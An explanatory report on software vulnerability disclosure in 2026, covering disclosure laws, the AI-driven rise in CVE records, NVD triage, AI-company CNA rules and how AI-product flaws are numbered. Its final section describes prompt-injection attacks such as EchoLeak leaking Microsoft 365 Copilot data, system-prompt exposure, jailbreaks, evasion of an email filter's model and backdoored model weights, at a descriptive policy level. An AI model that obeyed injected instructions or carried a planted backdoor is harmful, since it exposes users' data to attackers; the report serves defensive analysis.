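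The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026. A supplier that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. It must also tell its users about the vulnerability and what they can do. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties are too new for anyone to know whether they get flaws fixed sooner.

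In 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft. They feared that governments would stockpile information about unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. If a report went to all 27 national teams and ENISA, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁸, or about 2.8%. At 1% each, it would be about 24.5%.

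The EU responds that attackers already know about these flaws, so the victims have the most to gain from a warning. This is persuasive about the first attackers, but a leak could alert many more. The final law lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on for good security reasons, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

China's rule carries a greater risk of the same kind, because it also covers flaws that no attacker has found. It forbids most publication before a fix is ready and bars anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. Its defenders can argue that it gives the state time to protect hospitals and power stations, and gives researchers less chance to sell flaws to criminals.

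But the authorities can also pass the flaws to their own hackers. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how reports sent to the ministry reach bodies with ties to China's intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and thought the rule had probably contributed. The increase came after the rule took effect, although those hackers were improving anyway.

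An Alibaba engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache, following the practice of coordinated disclosure. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The suspension gives Chinese companies a reason to tell the state about a flaw at least as early as they tell the supplier.

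Foreign companies have started to take that into account. Microsoft gives security firms early details of flaws in its software so that their products can block attacks as soon as a patch is out. In August 2025, after a suspected leak of details about a SharePoint flaw, it stopped sending sample exploit code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms now get a written description instead, when the patch comes out.

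## Can the databases cope now that AI finds so many software flaws?

CVE numbering authorities published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). FIRST forecast about 50,000 for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks CVE data, forecast 70,135. The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, add up to 109,348 for 2026 as of December 5, far above both forecasts.

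| Month | New CVE records | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 1,245 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

Trackers' counts of CVE records differ slightly. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for the year on November 13, while the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. By either count, the total has at least doubled in a year.

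### Better naming or more flaws

The number of CVE records can rise because record-keeping has changed, even if software hasn't got worse and people haven't found more flaws. For example, the count jumped when the Linux kernel's developers became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of fixes that they had copied into older versions.

In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) made a similar case about early 2026, tracing most of the unexpected growth to two CNAs. GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws that had only had GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck, a CNA of last resort, went from 26 records to 837. Gamblin counted a record as needing prompt action if it was in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws or had an EPSS forecast above 10%. Fewer than 1% of the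 two CNAs' new records met that test.

Gamblin repeated the argument on July 30 at the CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled discovery, in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He said that CVE exists to name flaws, and that the list is growing partly because more organisations are naming them. He wanted people to measure exploitation and repairs instead of counting records.

This explains the spring figures fairly well but is a poor explanation for the autumn ones. In May, Gamblin cut his forecast for the year to 65,632 records, assuming that CNAs would carry on as they were. His model's forecast for November was 5,593 records, about a third of the actual number. Catching up on minor old advisories should also have lowered the share of serious flaws, but in Epoch AI's data the share rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in 2026.

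*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) covers only notable organisations, which in Epoch AI's data include Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. They disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before April. These organisations already had active CVE programs, so better naming is unlikely to explain their increase. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI search was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

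Some of the rise in severity may not be real. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through each CVSS judgement. But inflated scores wouldn't account for the growth in the total.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has been stable. Defenders could still face more danger as the number of recorded flaws grows, because 1.4% of 48,171 is about 670 flaws, and 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400.

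Google's threat researchers count exploited flaws differently and get much smaller numbers, but theirs are rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that the researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about 66% more per month. They attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for flaws that already had patches, and thought AI might be helping attackers compare the old code with the new. If they are right, installing patches quickly matters more than before, and there are also many more patches to install.

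### NIST stops analysing every record

NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record on April 15, 2026, when the monthly total was still a third of November's. Its staff had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

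The NVD still lists every record. Its analysts now plan to add product names, CWE labels and any missing severity scores only to records that meet at least one of three criteria, which appear in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*:

- The vulnerability is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. NIST aims to deal with these within one business day.
- The US federal government uses the software.
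- The software is "critical" under Executive Order 14028. This covers software with unusual power over a system, for example because it runs with administrator privileges or controls access to data.

NIST marks everything else "Lowest Priority", though anyone can email to ask it to analyse a particular record. It moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has already given one. It re-examines an edited record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis.

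Without a second score from the NVD, a supplier that rates its own flaws leniently now faces less of a check. But the NVD's scores were not always better. For example, it gave a trivial bug in curl a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The missing product names probably do more harm. Suppose someone finds a flaw in timetabling software that schools use but no federal agency has bought. The flaw has a CVE record, but a scanner that relies on the NVD's product names may miss it on a school's server. NIST argues that such flaws pose less systemic risk, but concedes that they may still be serious for the people who use the software.

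Without more staff, NIST seems to have had little choice. At its 2025 rate of about 3,500 records a month, it could have handled a fifth of what arrived in November. NIST says it is developing automated systems, and in August it asked the public how to modernise the database. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek describe one reply, which proposed four structural changes across the CVE system, not only to the NVD.

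### The people who have to read the reports

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. Bob Lord, one of the three who replied to NIST, and Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security polled the participants about their work. According to the CVE Program, 49% received and validated reports, 44% assigned or published CVE numbers, and some did both. For 31%, the main job was evaluating reports, assigning numbers or coordinating disclosure.

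Participants strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload. Some had at least ten times as many reports as before, though a few had noticed no meaningful change. Participants were divided on whether automation had saved them any manual work. Researchers, who find flaws, were generally more positive about it than open-source maintainers, who have to respond to them.

Jacobs and Lord treated the poll as a trial run for a broader survey. People who sign up for a forum on AI-discovered flaws are probably more affected than their colleagues, so the poll is better evidence of what the problem is like than of how common it is.

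Participants said maintainers could once dismiss many bad reports at a glance, but now a report may be long, fluent and professional, and still wrong. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described submissions that cite files and functions the project does not contain. Stig Palmquist, who spoke for an archive of open-source packages, said the length of AI-written reports makes genuine findings harder to assess. He wanted short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, ideally, a patch.

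Even accurate reports can waste time. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies find a flaw internally and then receive outside reports of the same flaw months later. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the flaw a number or write the fix.

Triage, the sorting of reports by whether they matter, is "the main bottleneck", according to the poll's summary. This is compatible with Gamblin's view, which was mostly about the people who use the finished list. A hospital can ignore nearly all of the CVE list by filtering for exploited flaws, but a volunteer maintainer has to read every incoming report to find the 1% that matter. So the number of reported flaws can be manageable for many defenders and still overwhelm the people they depend on for patches.

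Ayala's team is building a tool called MINT to do some of the reading. It checks whether the files named in a report exist, assesses the claimed severity against the project's policy and writes a summary for a person to verify. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted companies that depend on open-source code to contribute patches and expertise instead of leaving the work to maintainers.

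AI can also write fixes. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. His engineers could spend longer deciding whether a flaw was exploitable than it would take to repair it. A bank that runs its own code and updates it constantly can repair flaws without first deciding whether they are exploitable. This is riskier for the maintainer of a library used in thousands of other programs, because a fix could break them.

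### Rules for AI companies that assign numbers

Under the usual CVE rules, an AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's product has to report it to the CNA that covers that product. This process works less well for a company with thousands of findings than for a researcher with a few. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that works on CVE, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the program.

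The program's answer is a six-month pilot that lets frontier AI companies, those with the most capable models, become CNAs for the flaws they find in other people's products. The rules come from the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The program does not give a reason for each one, so the right-hand column is partly inference:

| What the AI company must do | What this prevents |
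|---|---|
| Have a person validate findings, and supply evidence that others can reproduce | Records of flaws that a model made up |
| Assign no number if the supplier is itself a CNA or another CNA's listing names it | An AI company overriding the people who know the code best |
| If a product's security policy names a different CNA, go to that CNA first | Two organisations numbering the same flaw |
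| Tell the supplier that it may use any CNA it likes | An AI company taking control of a small supplier's records |
| If the supplier is not a CNA, wait 72 hours before publishing, and publish only if no other CNA has | A silent supplier keeping a flaw out of the database indefinitely |
| Check for duplicate and overlapping findings | Several records for one bug |
| Notify the supplier before any public disclosure | Attackers learning of a flaw before anyone can fix it |
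| Offer a fix or workaround where feasible, unless the supplier doesn't want one | Maintainers getting all of the work |
| Assign no number if attackers could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up | Records that are technically correct but useless |
| Give every qualifying flaw that it discloses a CVE record, however minor | Flaws announced in a blog post that nobody can look up |

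The program also suggests questions for the company to ask its own model. One is whether an attacker who could reach the flaw could already do other, more obvious things. If so, fixing the flaw may not make the system much safer.

The 72-hour rule is the most likely to cause trouble. A volunteer maintainer away for a long weekend could come back to a public record of a flaw with no patch. The rule permits publication but does not require it, and participants also have to minimise avoidable zero-days. However, the pilot has no minimum embargo comparable to Project Zero's 90 days, so a lot depends on each company's own disclosure policy. A longer fixed wait would protect slow maintainers better but would leave users uninformed when a supplier never answers.

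On August 19, the CVE Board discussed how people in the CVE community had understood the pilot. It reaffirmed that participants work within the existing rules and scopes, and asked a small group to examine scope, duplicates and who gets credit for a finding. The program will review the results after six months and may extend, change or end the pilot.

Human validation takes time, and some maintainers may prefer to do without it. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sends AI-written reports to open-source projects that ask for them, without anyone at the company reviewing the reports first. That seems fair for a well-staffed project that wants to hear of flaws early, but it moves the triage to the maintainers, which is where forum participants said the shortage was.

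### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of trusted organisations, called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Infosecurity Magazine counted 40 members that month. The best-documented partner is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

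Anthropic gives Glasswing's members the means to find flaws themselves, whereas an ISAC passes on warnings. Each member can examine code that outsiders may never see. This also lowers the cost of searching, where free-riding is likely to do the most damage. Members get a capability early, much as companies under an embargo get the details of a single flaw early. The drawback is also the same, since software makers outside the group have to wait.

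The reported results vary enormously depending on what one counts:

| Result | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| High- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic says people found with Mythos Preview | More than 10,000 | May 22, 2026 |
| Firefox bugs found with Anthropic's models and fixed in versions 148 and 150 | 22 and 271 | May 5, 2026 |
| CVE records that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic | 442 | November 9, 2026 |

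The last figure is about 0.5% of the year's records. Several innocent explanations could account for the gap between 10,000 bugs and 442 records. Some of the bugs were still secret in May. A member that finds a flaw with Mythos may credit its own staff, in which case VulnCheck would not count it as Anthropic's. One record can also cover many bugs. Mozilla published 176 records in the first four months of 2026, fewer than the 293 Firefox bugs in the table, so many of those bugs must have shared a record or not had one yet. Some of the 10,000 may also have been duplicates or less serious than they looked.

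Whatever the true number is, Glasswing directly accounts for only a small part of the increase in reported flaws. Cornelißen attributes the rest to the many researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools. OpenAI started a programme similar to Glasswing for trusted partners on May 7.

The Firefox results are the most useful evidence that Glasswing helps, because they count fixed bugs. But a browser maker with a large engineering team and automatic updates is close to the ideal case. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with another of its programmes and set up three tiers of access to let more defenders use its models. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* welcomed the faster discovery but said that fixing the flaws was still the bottleneck.

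### Gold Eagle

If dozens of companies search the same popular libraries, they will find many of the same flaws and send each maintainer the same report several times. A central clearinghouse could prevent some of this duplication by collecting reports, checking and ranking them, and passing them to those affected. President Trump ordered the government to create one in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch as Gold Eagle on July 14.

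The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The directors of the National Security Agency and CISA also take part under the order, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three groups that the order seems meant for: AI companies that test software, software companies that write the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure that install them.

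*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, in The Record, describes the process as officials explained it to reporters. Gold Eagle first coordinates the scanning so that teams don't duplicate work on the same code. Findings arrive through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build, and the clearinghouse checks that they are real. Engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and work on fixes. A hub called VINTS handles secure sharing and disclosure. The Record expands the name as "Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment", which is also the full name of VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for its cases, so the two may be related.

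When Gold Eagle launched, it was already taking in and validating vulnerabilities, but officials were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks, which is the harder task. A central store of unpatched flaws in critical software would be a far more valuable target than vendor-sec, the Linux mailing list that an intruder broke into.

According to Mayer Brown, by late July the government had not named the participating companies or explained how it would choose software to test. It also had not said how long findings would stay inside the programme, whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime, or whether anyone had promised to write or install patches. The length of the secrecy period matters particularly because the National Security Agency has its own interest in undisclosed flaws. A company might reasonably want a written deadline before handing over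 its findings.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Much probably depends on what the engineers do. If they write a lot of good patches, they will relieve the shortage that maintainers described at the forum. If they mostly validate and rank flaws, maintainers will get cleaner reports but will still have to fix everything themselves. The White House did not say how many engineers there are.

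Gold Eagle also depends on a law and on commercial AI models that it does not control. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has since renewed only for short periods. Gold Eagle also planned to use commercial models such as Mythos, but the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline for a few weeks that summer, citing security worries.

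CISA's position is unclear too. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of its public discussions of a new AI task force. The experts he consulted thought the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may have an unannounced role. If it doesn't, the task force would have to build its own working relationships with operators, many of which already work with CISA.

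### A weakness in the mathematics

All of these arrangements depend on somebody being able to write a patch. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a discovery that does not meet this condition. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them) that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

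The flaw is in the mathematics, not in anyone's code. Apache could repair Log4j because it maintained the software, but a mathematical method used in thousands of products has no single supplier to notify. The remedy is to replace the method everywhere, and in this case replacements already exist. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses.

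The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, the exact dates of the discoveries and their own methods. A normal CVE record has to name a product, so one is impossible for now. The public announcement resembles OpenSSL's in 2016 that a fix was coming, but with a much longer wait.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion this vagueness caused over one week. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical and the companies say is unrelated. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged everyone to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, it joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even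 security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement on Saturday was partly an attempt to calm people down.

Naming the algorithms would have helped defenders decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Because nobody can protect the whole internet in a week, the case for withholding the names is stronger than the case for secrecy was with Meltdown, where the patches were nearly ready when the news came out.

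Still, two companies made their discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that others can do the same. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They had planned to move to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. This target covers only their own systems, and the period ends in about 200 days, which is close to the length of the planned Meltdown embargo.

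## Which flaws in AI products can get a CVE number?

Unlike the weaknesses in cryptography, an AI flaw usually has a single product that a CVE record can name, but it can be hard to tell which part of the product is at fault, or whether anything has failed. A typical AI product combines a model's weights, a framework (the code that loads and runs them) and an application that connects the model to people, files and other programs. The CVE Program's rules treat AI like any other technology, so a CNA still has to decide whether the flaw lets someone violate a security policy.

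| Where the flaw is | Example | Can it get a number? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch | Yes |
| A finished product built on a model | CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Usually, if it exposes data or gives an attacker control |
| Weights or training data that someone has tampered with | No well-known record | Disputed |
| The model's own behaviour | CVE-2019-20634 in Proofpoint's email filter | Rarely |

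Flaws in AI frameworks can clearly get CVE numbers. For example, PyTorch is a framework that many developers use to build and run models. Up to version 2.5.1, loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code, even with a setting meant to prevent this. The mistake was in PyTorch's own code, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could use prompt injection to make it leak private data without the user doing anything. The team told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence attackers had used the flaw (*Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft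 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, 2025).

EchoLeak fits the CVE definition easily, because it let someone read data they had no right to see. Microsoft, the CNA for its own products, reserved a number in April 2025 and published the record on June 11. The record lists Copilot as the affected product, so Microsoft did not have to settle whether the flaw was in the model or the code around it.

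The severity was less clear. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5, according to GCVE's copy of the record (2025). They disagreed on two of the eight CVSS judgements. Microsoft thought that the harm could extend past Copilot's own security boundary and that an attacker could alter some data, and the NVD disagreed on both points. The boundary judgement affected the score more, since agreeing with Microsoft only about altered data would have raised the NVD's score to 8.2. It is hard to say where an assistant's security boundary lies when it is designed to access other programs' files.

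Other prompt injections with CVE numbers range from serious to minor. CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker read a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) in GitLab, a platform for software projects. CVE-2026-126767, in a monitoring product called REMS, let a logged-in user see the hidden instructions its developer had given the chat assistant. VulnCheck, the CNA that published the record, scored it only 4.3. The instructions could help someone plan a further attack, but VulnCheck did not mention any leak of customer data in the record.

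### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA makes AI chips and also publishes frameworks and models. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for assigning a CVE number to a flaw in a model. First, the model must have failed at inference (turning inputs into outputs) in a way that violates a security property. Second, the problem must be unique to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it.

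NVIDIA thinks AI models themselves should almost never get CVE numbers. If an outsider copies a model by collecting its answers, NVIDIA holds that the application should have restricted access to the model. If a model reveals pieces of its training data, misclassifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign or is jailbroken, NVIDIA argues that it is still applying its weights as trained, and that the application should have detected the hostile input or limited its effects.

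NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, with the model in the place of the database. SQL is a language for querying databases. In a blind SQL injection attack, a badly written application lets an attacker send their own queries and extract secrets from the database a little at a time. The database answers every query correctly, so the vulnerability belongs to the application.

A recent record from Amazon supports this way of assigning numbers. Kiro Web is Amazon's online tool for writing software with AI agents. A flaw in it could let an attacker run commands in a customer's coding environment, but only when the agent used certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3-coder-next. Amazon assigned one number, CVE-2026-136267, to Kiro Web and none to the models. This seems sensible because Amazon could fix its own product but not other companies' models.

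But the choice of model clearly mattered too. The record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product, so someone who runs one of those models in a different product would have to read the description to learn that the model may need extra care. People who maintained programs with libwebp had a similar problem when the record for the libwebp flaw named only Chrome.

The SQL analogy is also imperfect because programmers can reliably keep database commands separate from the text that users type, but have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from user text in a language model. The CWE entry on prompt injection, which appears in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, explains that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. An application's maker can limit what an attacker gains, for instance by not letting the assistant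 send data outside the company, but the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

Databases also enforce permissions. If a database showed the payroll to an employee whose account had no access to it, the database would be at fault and would get the CVE number. Similarly, developers train models with safeguards to refuse some requests. When a model fails to refuse one of them, NVIDIA's answer that it is working as designed is not very convincing. Every faulty program follows its code, and people call the result a vulnerability because it differs from what the program's maker intended or promised.

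NVIDIA's reasoning therefore works better for a model published without promises than for one whose supplier advertises its safeguards. However, a broken promise can qualify a flaw for a CVE number only if the promise was about security.

OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks on these grounds. Its policy covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. OpenAI handles jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour through a separate reporting channel, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Jailbreaks fit the policy's criteria badly, as they do those of the 2015 sharing law, because they usually harm people outside the product. This is a better reason to withhold a CVE number than NVIDIA's claim that the model worked as designed.

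This reason does not apply when the model's job is security. CVE-2019-20634 covers an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. An outsider could learn enough about the filter's model to get malicious emails past it. The model scored emails as its training led it to, so the flaw would probably fail NVIDIA's first test, yet a filter that attackers can reliably fool is clearly a security problem. By the same logic, a jailbreak of an AI system that decides who may open a company's files should qualify for a CVE number.

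NVIDIA's second test is stricter than the CVE rules, which allow one number to cover a protocol flaw that affects hundreds of products. But NVIDIA is right about usefulness, because a CVE record for the general vulnerability of language models to jailbreaks would not help a hospital decide which of its systems to change.

### Backdoored weights

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models in which an attacker has planted a backdoor by adding malicious examples to the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally until it sees a certain mark and then mislabel the picture. NVIDIA accepts that such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking", because the backdoor is in a specific set of weights and other people can reproduce it.

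These weights resemble faulty software much more than a jailbroken chatbot does. A record could identify the affected file, and users could replace it with a clean one. Still, NVIDIA would often prefer to handle the problem by checking where data came from and whether files are authentic. Those checks can catch a file that someone altered after publication. They are less useful if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the file is then the one the developer meant to release.

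The security company Palo Alto Networks wants to go further. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE Program has concentrated on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. These attacks can stay hidden for a long time, and most security tools cannot recognise them because the tools are designed for software that follows fixed rules. The company would add AI flaws to systems such as CVE because defenders already use them, and it expects this to be faster than getting everyone to adopt a new system. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and would gain from a larger catalogue of threats, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

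The CVE rules exclude deliberately malicious software, but a legitimate product that someone has sabotaged can still get a number. In March 2024, the open-source compression tool xz received CVE-2024-3094 after someone hid a backdoor in two of its releases. A respected model with a secret backdoor seems comparable to xz, whereas a model that a criminal built and uploaded as a trap is closer to ordinary malware.

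The case for giving CVE numbers to poisoned datasets is weaker. Most of the harm comes from models trained on a poisoned dataset, and a company that uses one of those models may not know what data went into it. A CVE number would mainly help developers who keep good records of their training data.

Even a CVE number for model weights would not cover every copy. Developers often train a published model further for their own purposes. The new version is a different file with a different name, and the backdoor may survive in it, much as the Brotli flaw survived in pasted copies of the decoder.

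### Do users of a hosted model need a number?

GitLab's record lists three ranges of vulnerable versions. Companies that ran their own copy could look up the CVE number, check whether their version was listed, and update. EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft fixed the flaw there and customers had nothing to install.

OpenAI's policy is generally to assign CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. A flaw in ChatGPT exactly like EchoLeak would probably get no number, even though it would meet the CVE definition. Comparing the number of CVE records for Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI products is therefore a poor way to judge which are safer.

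Under the CVE Program's rules, a CVE number is meant to identify a vulnerability, which can be useful even if nobody has to install a patch. For example, a customer of a hosted service may want to know whether an attacker could have seen its data, whether it has to tell its own clients, and how often the supplier has had such problems.

To answer the first of these questions, the customer needs dates. Amazon's record for Kiro Web lists the flaw as present from May 18 to October 30, 2026, so a customer can check whether it used the service then. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has only a dash in place of a version and does not show when customers first became vulnerable.

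CVE numbers for hosted products can also create unnecessary work. On November 16, 2026, about 17 months after Microsoft announced the fix, EPSS still gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of attempted exploitation in the next 30 days, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. Attackers may still try to exploit it, but a company that ranks its repairs by EPSS would see EchoLeak near the top of its list and have nothing to repair. The company's software could filter out such records by their tag, if somebody has set that up.

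### Guidance from CVE and CWE

In July 2023, the CVE Board (2023) noted that CNAs needed guidance on AI. It already had one example of what should not get a number: "a model training issue is not a vulnerability". According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, AI and vulnerability specialists formed a working group in August 2024 to write the guidance.

The group surveyed its members about specific cases, and the CVE Board heard in January 2025 that the results were "surprisingly mixed". Agreement was difficult partly because people did not always distinguish a model from the system around it. CVE Board (2025) minutes from April show that the group also considered tagging AI-related records.

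By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The board was still deciding whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version seems to have appeared.

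According to Zafran, one of the group's early distinctions was that a prompt injection that only gets past a detection system should generally not get a number, but one that causes a familiar kind of security failure, such as the exposure of personal data, can. EchoLeak is clearly of the second kind. This rule is easier to apply than NVIDIA's tests because it depends on what happened to the victim, not on whether the model behaved as designed. It may be too narrow for products like Proofpoint's filter, where getting past detection is the failure.

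Without settled guidance, whether a flaw gets a CVE number can depend on which organisation the finder asks. In January 2026, the CVE Board discussed a dispute in which one CNA did not consider a reported flaw a vulnerability. A second CNA, acting for the researcher, disagreed and eventually published the record itself. The minutes do not identify the product, but AI flaws seem especially likely to produce such disputes.

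CWE, the catalogue of types of mistake, has moved faster. People in the CVE and CWE communities set up a separate AI group to find gaps in it, according to CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*. Anyone can submit a proposed weakness, and the group discusses whether it belongs in the catalogue before CWE publishes it. Cisco, one of whose teams helps lead the group, described its first results in 2024. The main AI entries now include:

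| Entry | The mistake | How it entered the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A system that recognises images or sounds does not cope with inputs altered to fool it | An older entry, revised for AI in July 2024 |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a model produces | New in July 2024 |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions | New in version 4.16 |
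| CWE-1434 | A product uses unsafe settings for how a model generates its answers | New in version 4.18, September 2025 |

A CWE entry is easier to write for AI because it does not need an affected product or a fix. CWE-1427 lists training among the stages at which the mistake can occur, if the training did not account for malicious inputs. This conflicts with NVIDIA's view that the weakness lies outside the model. It does not strictly contradict the board's 2023 remark, because a training mistake can be a weakness without being a vulnerability in itself.

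The CWE entries are hard to apply. According to the notes for CWE-1427, jailbreaks and prompt injections that arrive through untrusted outside material may need a different label. Microsoft labelled EchoLeak CWE-74, a broad category for all injection flaws, and that choice may be a reasonable reading of the notes.

CIRCL's database lists only 32 records with the CWE-1427 label, and at least one seems mislabeled. IBM applied the label to CVE-2026-124158, a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a user gain administrator privileges and has no apparent connection to language models. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that search for their components in places an attacker can control.

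### How many AI flaws have numbers

A search for CWE-1427 would find the IBM flaw but miss EchoLeak, so counting AI vulnerabilities requires another way to classify the records. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system had an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. It sorted the records into three categories, then matched the adversarial ones to NIST's list of attacks on AI.

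| Category | Share | Approximate number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain (ordinary vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks on how a model learns or responds) | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI records were therefore ordinary software flaws, like the one in PyTorch. This fits the working group's view that most problems lie outside the model. However, the evidence could be circular, because CNAs will not publish records about a model's behaviour if they think it falls outside the definition.

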